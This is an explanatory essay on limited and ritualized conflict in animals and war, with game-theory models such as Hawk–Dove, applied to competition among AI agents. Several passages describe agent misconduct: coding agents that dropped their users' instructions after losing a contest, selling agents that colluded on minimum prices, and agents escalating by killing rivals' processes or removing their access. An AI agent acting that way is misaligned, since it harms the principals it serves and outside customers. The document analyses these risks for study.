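# Ritualized and Limited Conflict as a Model for Competition Among AI Agents

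## What limited conflict is and why it might matter for AI agents

A limited conflict is a real contest over something both sides want, in which each side refrains from using some of the means it has. Many animals fight this way, and armies, duellists and rival towns sometimes have too. A limited conflict is also a ritualized contest if it follows a form that both sides recognise, such as a display, a duel or a match. The subject belongs mostly to biology, anthropology and the study of war, but it now bears on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by acting on their surroundings. People and companies are using these agents in shared codebases and markets, with instructions that can conflict.

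Two Amazonian lanceheads fought for about five minutes beside a trail in French Guiana on the morning of 1 April 2024. Lanceheads are venomous pit vipers, yet neither snake bit the other. *Bimodal Copulatory Locomotion and Ritualized Male–Male Combat in the Amazonian Lancehead* (Amorim, Prémel and colleagues, 2026) describes the bout from a series of photographs. The snakes reared up face to face, swayed, and wound their bodies together. One hooked its neck over the other and tried to force its rival's head to the ground. They toppled over, lay apart for about ten seconds and began again. Then one lowered its body and crawled into a tangle of roots. The observers did not handle the snakes and inferred from the style of wrestling that both were male.

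The Korean War of 1950–53 was a limited conflict on another scale. The United States did not use its nuclear weapons, and it did not bomb bases in China even though Chinese troops were fighting American troops in Korea. Millions of people still died. A conflict is limited if the two sides hold back some of what they could do, however terrible the fighting is.

A sporting contest meant to settle a dispute can lead to fighting instead. In stickball, a team game of the Choctaw and their neighbours, players throw and catch a small hard ball with pairs of sticks. According to the Choctaw Nation (2010), the Choctaw and the Creeks twice tried to settle a land dispute with a match, in about the 1790s. Both matches, one over a productive beaver pond and the other over a strip of land between two rivers, turned into battles.

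### Four parts

To settle a dispute, a limited conflict needs a limit on the means used, a way to decide the winner, concession by the loser, and a response to breaches.

The limit is usually on the kind of act rather than the degree of force. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) suggest in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* that this is because evolution can probably produce a snake that never uses its fangs on a rival more easily than one that uses them only up to a certain intensity. They see the same sort of line between fair and foul blows in boxing, and between conventional and nuclear weapons in war.

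A limit alone does not end a fight. The lanceheads had a test of leverage and the stickball teams had a score, but the armies in Korea had no agreed way to tell who had won, and their war stopped at an armistice. In a concession, the loser gives up the disputed thing without further fighting, as the beaten lancehead did when it crawled away. Neither stickball match produced a concession that lasted.

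Contestants breach the limits of a conflict when they escalate, moving from restrained means to more harmful ones. Maynard Smith and Price, who simulated animal contests on a computer, concluded that restraint is stable only if contestants answer escalation by escalating in return. Purely symbolic contests with no threat of retaliation would not last, because individuals that ignored the symbols would take every prize.

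Limited conflict is a form of conflict, though it is easy to confuse with cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates miscoordination, in which agents with shared goals fail to work together, from conflict, in which the failure comes from differing goals. In limited conflict, the rivals agree only that some ways of fighting are too damaging, and each still wants the other to lose.

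Limited conflict also doesn't need law. No court had authority over the Choctaw and the Creeks in the 1790s, so nobody could make a losing side give up the pond. When a match between the Choctaws and the Chickasaws became a mass brawl in 1903, federal marshals and the tribes' mounted police broke it up. A limited conflict may have an outside enforcer like this, but the interesting cases are those in which the rivals have none.

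### The puzzle of costly conflict

The central question about war in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is why two sides fight when both would prefer the same result without the damage. War always does some damage, so once it is over both sides can see that they would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand. We can't explain why they failed to agree by saying that each side expected to gain more than it lost, or that no world government was there to stop them.

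A model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how two rivals can both do better with a deal than with a war. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. In a war, A would win all of it with probability 0.6, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These add up to 0.8, so peace would save 0.2. Any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves both better off than fighting.

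Some explanations of war drop the assumption that leaders are rational, and others point to leaders who gain from war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon set both aside to look for other explanations, although he thought the gap between leaders and citizens was very important in practice. An AI agent could be in a similar position to those leaders. It acts for a principal, which is a person or organisation, and may lose nothing when the principal's server goes down.

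The first standard explanation for war between rational parties who bear their own costs is private information. Suppose B in the example is unsure of A's strength and thinks A's probability of winning a war is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. A weak A would accept 0.32, but a strong A would accept no less than 0.64. If B offers 0.64, A accepts whether weak or strong, and B keeps 0.36. If B offers 0.32, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.68, but a strong A fights and B's expected payoff is 0.16. The low offer is worth 0.42 to B on average, so B rationally accepts an even chance of war. A strong A cannot prevent this just by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement to get the better offer.

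The second answer is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. A rising power might promise to share its future gains with a declining one, but once it has risen it will have good reason to break the promise. In Powell's analysis, the declining side attacks early if the coming shift in power is large and fast enough. If war destroys a fifth of the value in dispute, the threshold is a fall of 25 percentage points in the declining side's chance of winning, provided that side gives the future enough weight.

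The third and weaker answer is that states may have no compromise available when they fight over something indivisible, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon accepted the logic but doubted that it explains many wars, since states can usually add side-payments or take turns. Powell went further and showed that the underlying problem is commitment. The rivals could draw lots, with the same odds that war would give them. In the first example, A would then expect 0.6 instead of 0.48, and B 0.4 instead of 0.32. But the loser would still have its army, and nothing would oblige it to accept the result.

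Biologists had met the same difficulty earlier. Maynard Smith (1974) wrote in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that rational beings would toss a coin over each prize and the loser would leave at once. The stickball matches were an attempt at something similar, replacing a fight with a less harmful contest. A contest of strength has an advantage over a coin toss if it resembles the fight it replaces, because the loser learns that it would probably lose the fight too and so has a self-interested reason to concede.

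### Why greater capability may not be enough

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* argues that being very capable is not enough to ensure that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) always settle rather than fight, even though they could have tools for reaching agreement that no state has. An AGI could let a rival inspect a copy of it to verify its strength and commitments. Two AGIs could build a successor whose only goal was to carry out their treaty. An AGI could also reveal its secrets on condition that the other side first commits to a particular bargain, and agents able to do this always have some efficient settlement available.

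Part of the problem is timing. Designing a more transparent successor may be slow, and an agent that stops to do it may fall behind a rival that does not. AI systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can examine an opponent's inner workings, in which case early systems would handle these problems little better than people do. Even mature systems could lack the computing power they need, if the only way to learn how willing a rival is to fight were to run computationally demanding simulations of it.

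Even if agents could inspect each other perfectly, they could still make incompatible commitments. If two agents each commit to a minimum demand before knowing what the other has done, their demands can add up to more than there is to share. A greater ability to make commitments might increase the danger, since an agent has more reason to make threats when they are credible. Some agents may also not treat conflict as a loss. Training that rewards an agent for scoring higher than its rivals, rather than for scoring well, gives it a reason to harm them even if doing so somewhat lowers its own score. Spite can evolve in animals in the same way.

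Clifton's argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how often capable systems would fight. It still gives reason to doubt that intelligent agents will show restraint without any planning for it. It also indicates what a limited conflict would need: a contest that reveals private information, a shared rule that keeps demands compatible, and a response to breaches that substitutes for the binding promise neither side can make.

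### The Hawk–Dove game

The simplest model of restraint is the Hawk–Dove game, which has the same structure as the game economists call Chicken. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, describe two strategies that each rival can use. A Hawk escalates until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. A win adds V to a rival's score and an injury subtracts C. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured. Two Doves also have equal chances of winning, but neither is injured.

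The table gives the payoff to the player named on the left, first in general and then for a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

If everyone displayed, each side would average 2 per contest. That population cannot last, because a single Hawk among Doves gets 4 every time, so Hawks multiply. A population of Hawks cannot last either, because they average −3 against each other while a lone Dove among them gets 0. The population settles at the mix where Hawks and Doves do equally well. If p is the share of Hawks, a Hawk averages −3p + 4(1 − p) and a Dove averages 2(1 − p). These are equal when p = V/C = 4/10 = 0.4, and both then average 1.2.

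The difference between 1.2 and 2 is the average loss from fighting. Two Hawks meet in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of contests, and one of them loses 10 each time. Averaged over both contestants in all contests, that is a loss of 0.8 each. Everyone would do better if everyone displayed, but no individual can bring that about by displaying. If the prize is worth more than the loss from injury, even this partial restraint disappears and escalating is always the better choice.

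The mixture of 40% Hawk and 60% Dove is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare alternative can outdo it once nearly everyone follows it. Formally, strategy I is stable if it earns more against I than any alternative J does. If some J earns exactly as much against I, then I must earn more against J than J earns against itself. This second condition applies here because Hawks and Doves both earn 1.2 against the mixture, the same as the mixture earns against itself. Against a Hawk, the mixture earns 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2, more than the −3 that Hawks earn against each other. Against a Dove, it earns 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, more than the 2 that Doves earn against each other, so neither Hawks nor Doves can spread. The 40% may describe individuals that each fight four times in ten or a population in which four in ten always fight.

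Maynard Smith and Parker point out that stability is relative to the available alternatives, and real animals have more than two. They also seem to fight less than the example suggests. In Science News' *Fighting like an animal doesn’t always mean a duel to the death* (2018), the biologist Douglas Emlen recalled an old study of about 1,308 sparring matches between caribou in Alaska, which found that only six, under half of one per cent, became violent. Sparring caribou may have less at stake than rivals at the height of the mating season, so the comparison is loose, but Hawk and Dove are plainly too few strategies to describe real animals. In their 1973 simulation, Maynard Smith and Price had already added animals that retaliate, and restraint did much better.

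The payoffs need to be redefined before anyone applies them to AI. In animals they stand for offspring, which puts food, mates and wounds on a single scale. AI agents have no such natural unit. The closest equivalent is whatever determines which agents developers train further and customers keep using, and that might favor Hawks or work against them.

### What would count as success

For AI agents, a workable form of limited conflict would have to pass three tests.

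Limited conflict should do less damage across all disputes than the fights it replaces. Making a fight safer for the attacker can increase the total damage. Bare-knuckle boxers who punched a skull often broke bones in the hand. The biologist Sarah Lane told Science News that after gloves came in around 1897, those fractures nearly disappeared from match records, but deaths began to appear. Old match records are weak evidence that gloves caused the deaths, though it is plausible that boxers hit harder once punching hurt them less. Agents that can contest a resource at little risk to themselves might likewise do so far more often.

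The losers should also keep accepting the outcome, even when they have the means to reopen the dispute. An agent that stands down but returns an hour later with a better plan of attack has only paused the conflict.

Finally, the arrangement should harm neither principals nor outsiders. Someone has to lose a contest over a single prize, so losing does not in itself harm the principal. It does if the agent gives away something it had no authority to give, or if the principal ends up worse off than it would have been after an open fight. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes coding agents that ended a fight by holding a contest, after which the losers conceded and dropped their users' instructions. Agents can harm outsiders by cooperating too closely. In a pricing game from the same work, rival sellers had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.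 They all accepted the terms and stopped hurting one another, but at their customers' expense.

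## Injury, retaliation and the future: when restraint pays the individual

For much of the twentieth century, biologists explained restraint in animal fights by its benefit to the species. In 1956, as Maynard Smith recalled, Julian Huxley said that animals rarely use dangerous weapons on their own kind because "it would militate against the survival of the species". Konrad Lorenz made a similar argument in his 1963 book on aggression.

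Biologists had many examples of restraint in animal fights to explain. Male mule deer crash their antlers together furiously but do not attack when a rival turns away and exposes its side. Arabian oryx have long horns that point backwards, so two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to aim at each other.

Maynard Smith and Price objected that natural selection rarely works for the good of a species. One unrestrained male among restrained ones would win more mates, and his sons would spread the habit even if the species suffered. Selection between groups can outweigh this only in special circumstances. A better explanation would have to show that holding back benefits the animal that does it.

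According to *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023), the explanation they tested seems to have come from Cold War strategy. Strategists such as Thomas Schelling had argued that two powers could keep each other from escalating by threatening to retaliate. Price knew this work well and had a contract to write a book on the Cold War, though he never finished it. In 1968 he sent *Nature* a manuscript about antlers and combat. The journal rejected it as too long, but the reviewer, Maynard Smith, was impressed.

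### The 1973 simulation

In Maynard Smith and Price's computer model, two equally strong animals take turns. On each turn, an animal can use a conventional tactic, such as wrestling, use a dangerous one, such as biting, or retreat. Each dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreats. The winner gains 60 points, and a seriously injured animal loses 100. If a dangerous move does no serious harm, its target loses 2 points for a scratch. An animal that retreats unhurt loses no points. Any animal that avoids serious injury gains up to 20 points for the time and energy saved by a short contest.

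Maynard Smith and Price gave the animals five strategies:

- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and flees as soon as it meets them.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics, and stops only when it is seriously injured or its opponent retreats.
- Bully attacks a peaceful opponent, switches to conventional tactics if the opponent hits back, and retreats if it is hit again.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless its opponent attacks, and then attacks in return.
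- Prober-Retaliator does the same, but on about one move in twenty it tries a dangerous tactic and carries on if the opponent does not respond.

They simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left.

| | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator | Against Mouse | Against Bully | Against Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
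| **Hawk** | −19.5 | −18.1 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −18.9 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 23.1 |
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 11.9 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 11.2 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | −20.1 | 26.9 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 21.9 |

If nearly everyone is a Hawk, only the payoffs against Hawks, in the first column, matter. Hawks average −19.5 against each other because every fight between them ends with one seriously injured. A Mouse that runs away at once gets 19.5, almost all of it for saving time, and a Bully gets 4.9. Mice and Bullies therefore spread, and the population does not remain almost entirely Hawks.

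Two Retaliators settle their contest without injury and average 29.0 each, about half the value of the prize. A Hawk averages −18.1 against a Retaliator, because the Retaliator fights back. A Bully averages 11.9 against a Retaliator, and a Prober-Retaliator averages 26.9. Only a Mouse does as well against a Retaliator as another Retaliator does, because the two behave identically until somebody attacks.

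Maynard Smith and Price expected real populations to consist mainly of Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators. Probing helps only against Mice, and once Mice exceed about 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators take over from Retaliators. They expected some probing because young, old, sick and injured animals would behave like Mice whatever their genes.

### What makes Hawk win

Maynard Smith and Price named two large changes to their model that would make Hawk stable. One was to raise the chance of serious injury from a single dangerous move from 10% to 90%. The animal that strikes first then usually wins before the other can retaliate. They thought species with such dangerous weapons were probably rare, since the weapons would also kill relatives.

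Extreme danger rewards striking first only if the blow lands before its target can get away. The Mouse in the model flees before it can be hurt, so it would score about 20 against a Hawk at any level of danger. Two Hawks would average −10 at best, since one gains at most 80 and the other loses 100.

The other change was to subtract 100 from the payoff for retreating unhurt, the same penalty as for a serious injury. This would describe an animal that fights only once in its life and must win to reproduce. When two Retaliators fight, one always retreats in the end, so their average payoff would fall by 50, from 29 to −21. A Hawk never retreats unhurt, so it would still average −18.1 against Retaliators, and Hawks would spread.

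With the published payoffs, a Hawk starts to outscore the Retaliators around it when the penalty for retreating reaches about 94. An all-Hawk population resists invasion at a much lower penalty, because above 39 even a Mouse scores worse among Hawks than the Hawks do. Maynard Smith and Price also considered a long-lived species with many chances to mate, and set the penalty for serious injury at 500. Selection would then favor caution even more strongly.

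### Corrections to the numbers

J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves soon questioned whether the figures supported the conclusion, in a 1975 note in *Nature* cited by Leimar and McNamara. One weakness is that Retaliator does not meet the formal definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy. Mouse and Retaliator score equally against Retaliator, so Retaliator would have to score higher against Mouse than Mouse does against itself. In the table, both score 29.0.

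Because nothing selects against Mice, they can accumulate among Retaliators by chance. The payoffs imply that Bullies can invade once Mice make up about 25% of the population, and Hawks once they make up about 48%. *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues, 1981) follows this process in a simplified version of the game. Mice drift in until aggressive strategies can profit from them, and the population may then go through a whole cycle before it returns to Retaliators. In this version, Retaliators prevail even if the gain from the prize exceeds the loss from an injury, whereas the Hawk–Dove game then leaves only Hawks.

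A population can also settle into a violent state and stay there. Zeeman reports in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* that Retaliator is only weakly stable in the original game. Altering the game so that small changes in the payoffs no longer matter makes Retaliator properly stable, but it also makes a mixture of Hawks and Bullies stable.

Under the 1973 payoffs, 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies form such a mixture, and both average 20.4. A Mouse would get 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator about 14 and a Retaliator about 11, so none of them can spread from small numbers. If everyone were a Retaliator, each would earn 29. But Retaliators would have to make up about a fifth of the population before they did better than the average Hawk or Bully, assuming the Hawks and Bullies stayed in the same proportions.

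Adding Retaliators to the Hawk–Dove game gives much the same result. *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes* describes the stable outcome as a mixture of Hawks and Doves. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, Hawks and Doves in that mixture each earn 1.2 on average. A Retaliator among them earns 0 on average, because it fights every Hawk it meets and does no better than a Dove against Doves.

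Mistakes can undermine restraint. *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (2017) models players that often carry out a strategy they didn't intend. If their error rate is high enough, Hawk is stable against both Doves and Retaliators.

The 1973 paper's general claim, that selection on individuals can limit animal conflict, has held up better than its figures. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) still credit the paper with showing this in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*. The corrections do make the claim more conditional, because retaliation can sustain restraint that is already common but may not be able to establish it, and restraint can be undermined by too many individuals who never fight back.

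### How much future the loser keeps

Fifty years after the simulation, Leimar and McNamara argue that retaliation isn't the crucial factor. Dangerous fighting should evolve when winning now is worth a lot compared with the reproduction an animal can still expect afterwards. An animal with many later chances to mate risks them all by fighting but keeps them if it withdraws. A weaker animal that would have no later chances even if it withdrew might as well fight to the death.

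Suppose that an animal that loses a fight in the Hawk–Dove game loses its whole future. If the prize is worth 4 and the future is worth 10, the share of Hawks is 40%, the same as with an injury cost of 10. If the future is worth only 5, the share rises to 80%, and at 4 or below every animal escalates.

This changes the emphasis of the 1973 argument more than it contradicts it. Maynard Smith and Price had given two reasons for restraint: retaliation injures Hawks, and an animal that retreats may still mate later. These reasons work together, because an injured animal's chances of mating later determine how much it loses from the injury. Retaliation therefore cannot deter an animal that has no such chances.

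Honeybee queens are the clearest case of rivals fighting despite the risk of retaliation. Several young queens may emerge in a colony, but at most one can inherit it. They fight to the death, even though they are probably relatives and each can expect the other to sting.

Male fig wasps provide a more graded test. Males that emerge inside the same fig fight dangerously over the females there. Leimar and McNamara cite a comparison across species that found more severe injuries in those where fewer females emerge per fig. This is a correlation, but it is in the predicted direction and is stronger evidence than a single violent species would be.

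Male bowl and doily spiders fight over females' webs, which are valuable because they are hard to find. Some of these contests end in a lethal injury, and others end when one male gives up. In 1991, Leimar, Steven Austad and Magnus Enquist fitted a model of dangerous fighting to data on these contests. The model predicted which way a contest would end, as well as other features of the fights. This is the most detailed of the three tests, although fitting the parameters to the data gave the model some freedom to match them.

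None of these cases separates the effect of a short future from that of a valuable prize. When females are scarce, the present mating is worth more and later ones are harder to get. The evidence therefore supports the idea that how animals fight depends on the value of the prize relative to their future prospects, but it doesn't show that lifespan alone decides it.

The weapons fit the same pattern. Leimar and McNamara contrast the queens' stings and the wasps' mandibles, which evolved to maim and kill, with the horns and antlers of many other animals. Horns and antlers often began as small, dangerous spikes and became large structures suited to display and pushing, which let rivals judge each other's strength.

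### One task or many

Extending this to AI agents is an inference from animals, with further training and continued use taking the place of offspring.

An agent whose whole payoff rests on one task resembles a fig wasp. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward for finishing a job on a server, another agent needs the same server, and nothing after the job affects either agent's score. The first agent scores zero whether it gives way or fights and loses, so it may as well fight. Hawk won in the 1973 model under these conditions.

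An agent that will be used again has more reason to concede if a record of its conduct follows it. Suppose each task is worth 1 and escalating gives the agent an even chance of completing the disputed one, so escalating is worth 0.5. If escalating also carries a 5% risk that the operator withdraws the agent for good, the expected loss is 0.05 for every later task. Conceding is then better when the agent can expect more than ten later tasks. If nobody records what the agent did, escalating carries no such risk, and future tasks give the agent no reason to concede.

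The agent's training must also account for those later tasks. A company may plan to use an agent for years but train it on separate episodes, each scored on its own. The training may then give the agent little reason to protect the company's long-term interests. Agents can also pick up habits of restraint or aggression that these incentives do not explain, so the argument predicts a tendency at most.

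The speed of an attack may matter as much as the future. Some commands can stop a rival's process or remove its access at once. An agent that can issue one is closer to the 90% case than the 10% case, because the rival may be unable to respond. The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the victim can still retaliate or someone else will do so for it.

A long future also makes an agent easier to intimidate. Maynard Smith and Price noticed that the best response to a Hawk is to retreat, so an animal can gain by seeming recklessly aggressive if its opponents believe it. They suggested the example of musth, a periodic state in which a bull elephant becomes wildly aggressive and a dark fluid runs down its face. Other elephants avoid it, and it may keep some of the status it gains afterward. An agent known to care only about its present task could have the same advantage over agents that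 expect to be used again. There would be less fighting, but the reckless agent's developer would profit.

Training all the other agents to give way would not solve this. In the 1973 payoffs, the presence of Mice allows Bullies and Hawks to invade a population of Retaliators. Aggressive agents could benefit in the same way from a group in which many agents always give way.

### Copies and restarts

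An animal that dies in a fight is gone, but an operator can restart an agent or run a thousand copies of it. Restarting and copying both weaken the analogy, and they can have opposite effects.

A defeated agent that returns from a saved state within seconds has lost very little, which can weaken the case for restraint. If the 1973 model had no 100-point injury penalty, restraint would lose its advantage. Two Hawks would average about 30 against each other instead of −19.5, while a Mouse among them would still get 19.5. A Hawk among Retaliators would get about 32, more than the 29 they get from each other. Files destroyed in the fight might be gone for good, so the principals could suffer heavy losses while the agents suffered almost none.

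But restarting can also reduce what an agent loses by conceding, because an agent that stands down may be able to run its task an hour later or on another machine. An agent has reason to concede if conceding leaves it better off than losing a fight would. Restarting removes that reason if it restores the defeated agent completely, but not if defeat or misconduct has effects that outlast the restart, such as lost work, withdrawn permissions or a bad record.

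If a developer judges all the copies of a model together, one copy's behavior can affect whether the others stay in use. Even a copy that exists for a single task then has something like a future through the other copies, so the comparison with the fig wasp fails. The comparison holds if the developer scores each copy separately and keeps whatever training produces the most wins.

Copies may also meet one another often. *When Doves Conspire* (1980) modified the early models to let animals meet others with the same strategy more often than by chance, and found that this favors fighting tactics that do no damage. In a Hawk–Dove game where the prize is worth 4 points and an injury takes away 10, a population of Doves can resist Hawks if more than two in seven encounters are guaranteed to be with an opponent of the same type and the rest are random, because Hawks then injure each other too often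 to do better than Doves.

Similar agents can still fight, as the honeybee queens show. Two copies working for different customers may compete for a server that only one can have. The damage they do each other will count against their strategy only if the developer includes both sides' losses when deciding what to train or keep. Developers can do this by judging a group of agents on its combined results. That would be a form of group selection, which Maynard Smith and Price thought was seldom strong enough in nature to explain restraint.

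## Contests that measure who would win

Retaliation and the hope of later chances explain why rivals might avoid their most dangerous weapons, but not why stags roar at each other before fighting, or which of the two leaves. The biologist Geoff Parker proposed in 1974 that restrained fighting lets rivals assess who would probably win if they escalated. The likely loser can then leave before it gets hurt, and the likely winner takes the prize without a dangerous fight. In Leimar and McNamara's account, Parker still expected some contests to turn dangerous, mainly when the rivals were too similar for restrained fighting to show who would win.

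A stronger animal should sometimes withdraw because the prize is worth more to its opponent. *So we all choose our own assessment rules?* (Parker, 2019) restates the original rule as a comparison of two ratios. Each contestant's ratio is the value of the prize to it, V, divided by the rate at which it incurs losses in the contest, c, and the contestant with the smaller V/c should withdraw. Suppose a carcass is worth 10 to each of two animals, and the stronger one loses 1 per minute by fighting while the weaker one loses 2. The stronger animal could fight for ten minutes before losing more than the carcass is worth and the weaker one for only five, so the weaker one should leave at once. If the weaker animal is starving and the carcass is worth 30 to it, its limit rises to fifteen minutes and the stronger animal should leave.

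### A fight as a series of samples

Strangers do not know these ratios when they meet. The sequential assessment game, which Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar introduced in 1983, treats a fight as a way of estimating them. *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* uses a version in which each animal, in every round, loses some fitness, gets a noisy impression of its strength relative to its opponent's, and decides whether to give up. It gives up once it is certain enough that it is weaker.

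The impressions work like repeated measurements. If the random errors in each round are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n rounds has a standard error of σ/√n. Suppose the true gap in strength is 0.5 and σ is 1. After 4 rounds the standard error is 0.5, as large as the gap, and an animal has about a 16% chance of misjudging which is stronger. After 16 rounds the standard error is 0.25 and the chance falls to about 2%. These percentages assume that the errors follow a normal distribution.

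| Rounds | Error of the average | Chance of misjudging a gap of 0.5 | Chance of misjudging a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 16% | 42% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2% | 34% |
| 64 | 0.125 | under 0.01% | 21% |

A gap one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many rounds to detect with the same confidence. Rivals with a gap of 0.1 would need 400 rounds to reduce the chance of a mistake to 2%. The model therefore predicts that close matches last longest and are the most likely to escalate.

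An animal leaves when its estimate of its own advantage drops below a threshold. The threshold has to start far below zero because early estimates are unreliable. An animal that wanted to be about 98% sure it was weaker before leaving would go if its estimate were below −2 after one round, −1 after four or −0.5 after sixteen. A stronger animal that checks after every round has several chances to leave by mistake, so its overall risk of doing so is higher than 2%. The threshold should be lower when the prize is more valuable and higher when fighting is more harmful.

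The weaker animal loses a lot by waiting for certainty. In the turn-taking model, an animal's loss per round is e raised to the power of its opponent's strength minus its own. If their strengths differ by 0.5, the weaker animal loses about 1.65 per round and the stronger one 0.61. Leaving after 4 rounds instead of 16 reduces the weaker animal's total loss by about 20. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981) reached a similar conclusion from a related model, finding that selection favors short contests when losses from fighting are large relative to the prize, each round is informative, and the rivals differ greatly in strength.

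### Red deer and cichlids

Red deer stags compete for groups of females in the autumn mating season, and their contests can go through three stages. Two stags roar at each other, then walk up and down side by side, and finally lock antlers and push. Roaring alone settles about half the disputes, according to *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, which draws on field studies of the deer.

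The stags have good reason to stop there. Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues found in *The logical stag* (1979) that up to 6% of the stags competing for mates suffer a permanent injury each year. A stag that ran a 6% risk in each of five seasons would have about a 27% chance of a permanent injury. The stags tended to avoid rivals they were unlikely to beat, and fought most often and most intensely where they had most to gain.

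Clutton-Brock (1982), in *The Functions of Antlers*, found little evidence that stags judge opponents by their antlers. On the Scottish island of Rhum, mature stags did not consistently avoid or lose to opponents with larger antlers. Several studies had linked antler weight or the number of points to fighting ability or rank, but heavier stags also have heavier antlers, and no study had separated the effects of antlers and body weight. Antlers also stay the same size throughout the mating season, while the stag loses condition. Its roaring and walking change as its body weakens, so roaring and walking contests give a more current measure of its strength.

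Males of *Nannacara anomala*, a small South American cichlid, fight in a similar sequence. They display side-on, beat their tails at each other and then wrestle mouth to mouth. For *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala* (1986), Enquist and Jakobsson staged fights between fish of clearly different weights. Fights lasted longer when the difference was smaller, and were more likely to escalate from tail-beating to mouth-wrestling. Leimar and McNamara report that a version of the sequential assessment game with several kinds of behavior reproduced the order of the stages. Less demanding displays that reveal little come first, and more demanding, more informative acts follow if the fish are still evenly matched.

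A related fish gave similar results over a wider range of weight differences. *Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests* describes fights in which the heavier fish weighed from 1.02 to 4.86 times as much as the lighter one. The fish displayed, bit, mouth-wrestled and circled in a consistent order, and the fights were shorter when the difference in weight was larger.

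### Judging the rival or only oneself

Fights between unequal rivals would also be short if neither animal paid attention to the other's strength. Suppose each animal fights until it reaches its own limit, which ranges from one minute for the weakest to ten for the strongest. A ten-minute animal would then fight a nine-minute animal for nine minutes and a one-minute animal for one. Biologists call this self-assessment, whereas the sequential assessment game assumes mutual assessment. Weller, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, credit Taylor and Elwood with showing that researchers had often mistaken one for the other. The results from both cichlids are therefore weaker evidence for mutual assessment than they seem.

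A better test measures separately how the winner's strength and the loser's strength affect the length of a fight. Under self-assessment, fights last longer when the loser is stronger, but the winner's strength has little effect. Under mutual assessment, the loser leaves sooner when the winner is stronger. However, a stronger winner might also shorten a fight by injuring its opponent faster, even if the loser judges only its own injuries. *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies* (Camerlink, Turner and colleagues, 2017) explains how evenly matched pairs can separate these cases. Two strong animals should fight for longer than two weak ones if animals fight until their injuries reach a limit, but the pair's strength should not affect the length of the fight if they judge the difference between them.

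In *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) compared winners and losers in 36 species. They expected species that fight with weapons to use mutual assessment, because those animals would benefit most from leaving a losing fight early. In the 22 species with weapons, however, fights lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength had no consistent effect, which is the pattern of self-assessment. Of the 14 species without weapons, five fitted self-assessment, five fitted mutual assessment and four fitted neither.

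Massote and colleagues suggest that some animals may be unable to gather information about a rival while grappling with it. They also suggest that weapons evolve where losers have few other chances to reproduce, so an animal gains little by leaving a fight early. This fits the argument that how animals fight depends on their chances to reproduce later if they lose, although the meta-analysis did not measure those chances. It classed fights as harmful if the animals used weapons on each other, since nobody knows how much harm a fight does over an animal's lifetime in most species.

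The result counts against mutual assessment as a general account of dangerous fights, but animals may still judge each other before the danger starts. Killifish assess each other in the early stages and rely on self-assessment once they escalate. Researchers who measure only the length of the whole fight can miss such a switch, and they may learn more about assessment from contests that end before a fight than from those that lead to one.

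Camerlink and colleagues found a switch of this sort in young pigs, which they tested in two contests three weeks apart. In the first contest, the pigs showed self-assessment. In the second, pigs whose only experience was the first contest showed mutual assessment, but only before the fighting started. Pigs that had also been put into a group of strangers, and had fought repeatedly, went back to self-assessment. An animal may therefore get better at assessing a rival after a little experience, but learn to rely on its own limits after a lot. *Further mismeasures of animal contests* argues more generally that researchers should stop assigning each species a single strategy, because an individual can change strategy between contests and even within one.

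Tampering with a signal gives more direct evidence than the length of a fight. Funnel-web spiders competing for a web vibrate it, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider retreats. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, reports that gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner. The added weight changes the vibrations the rival feels, so the rival must be responding to them.

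### Signals that are hard to fake

Sampling over more rounds averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct the error from the lead weight, because the weight makes the spider seem heavier in every round. Assessment therefore requires signals that a weak animal cannot easily produce.

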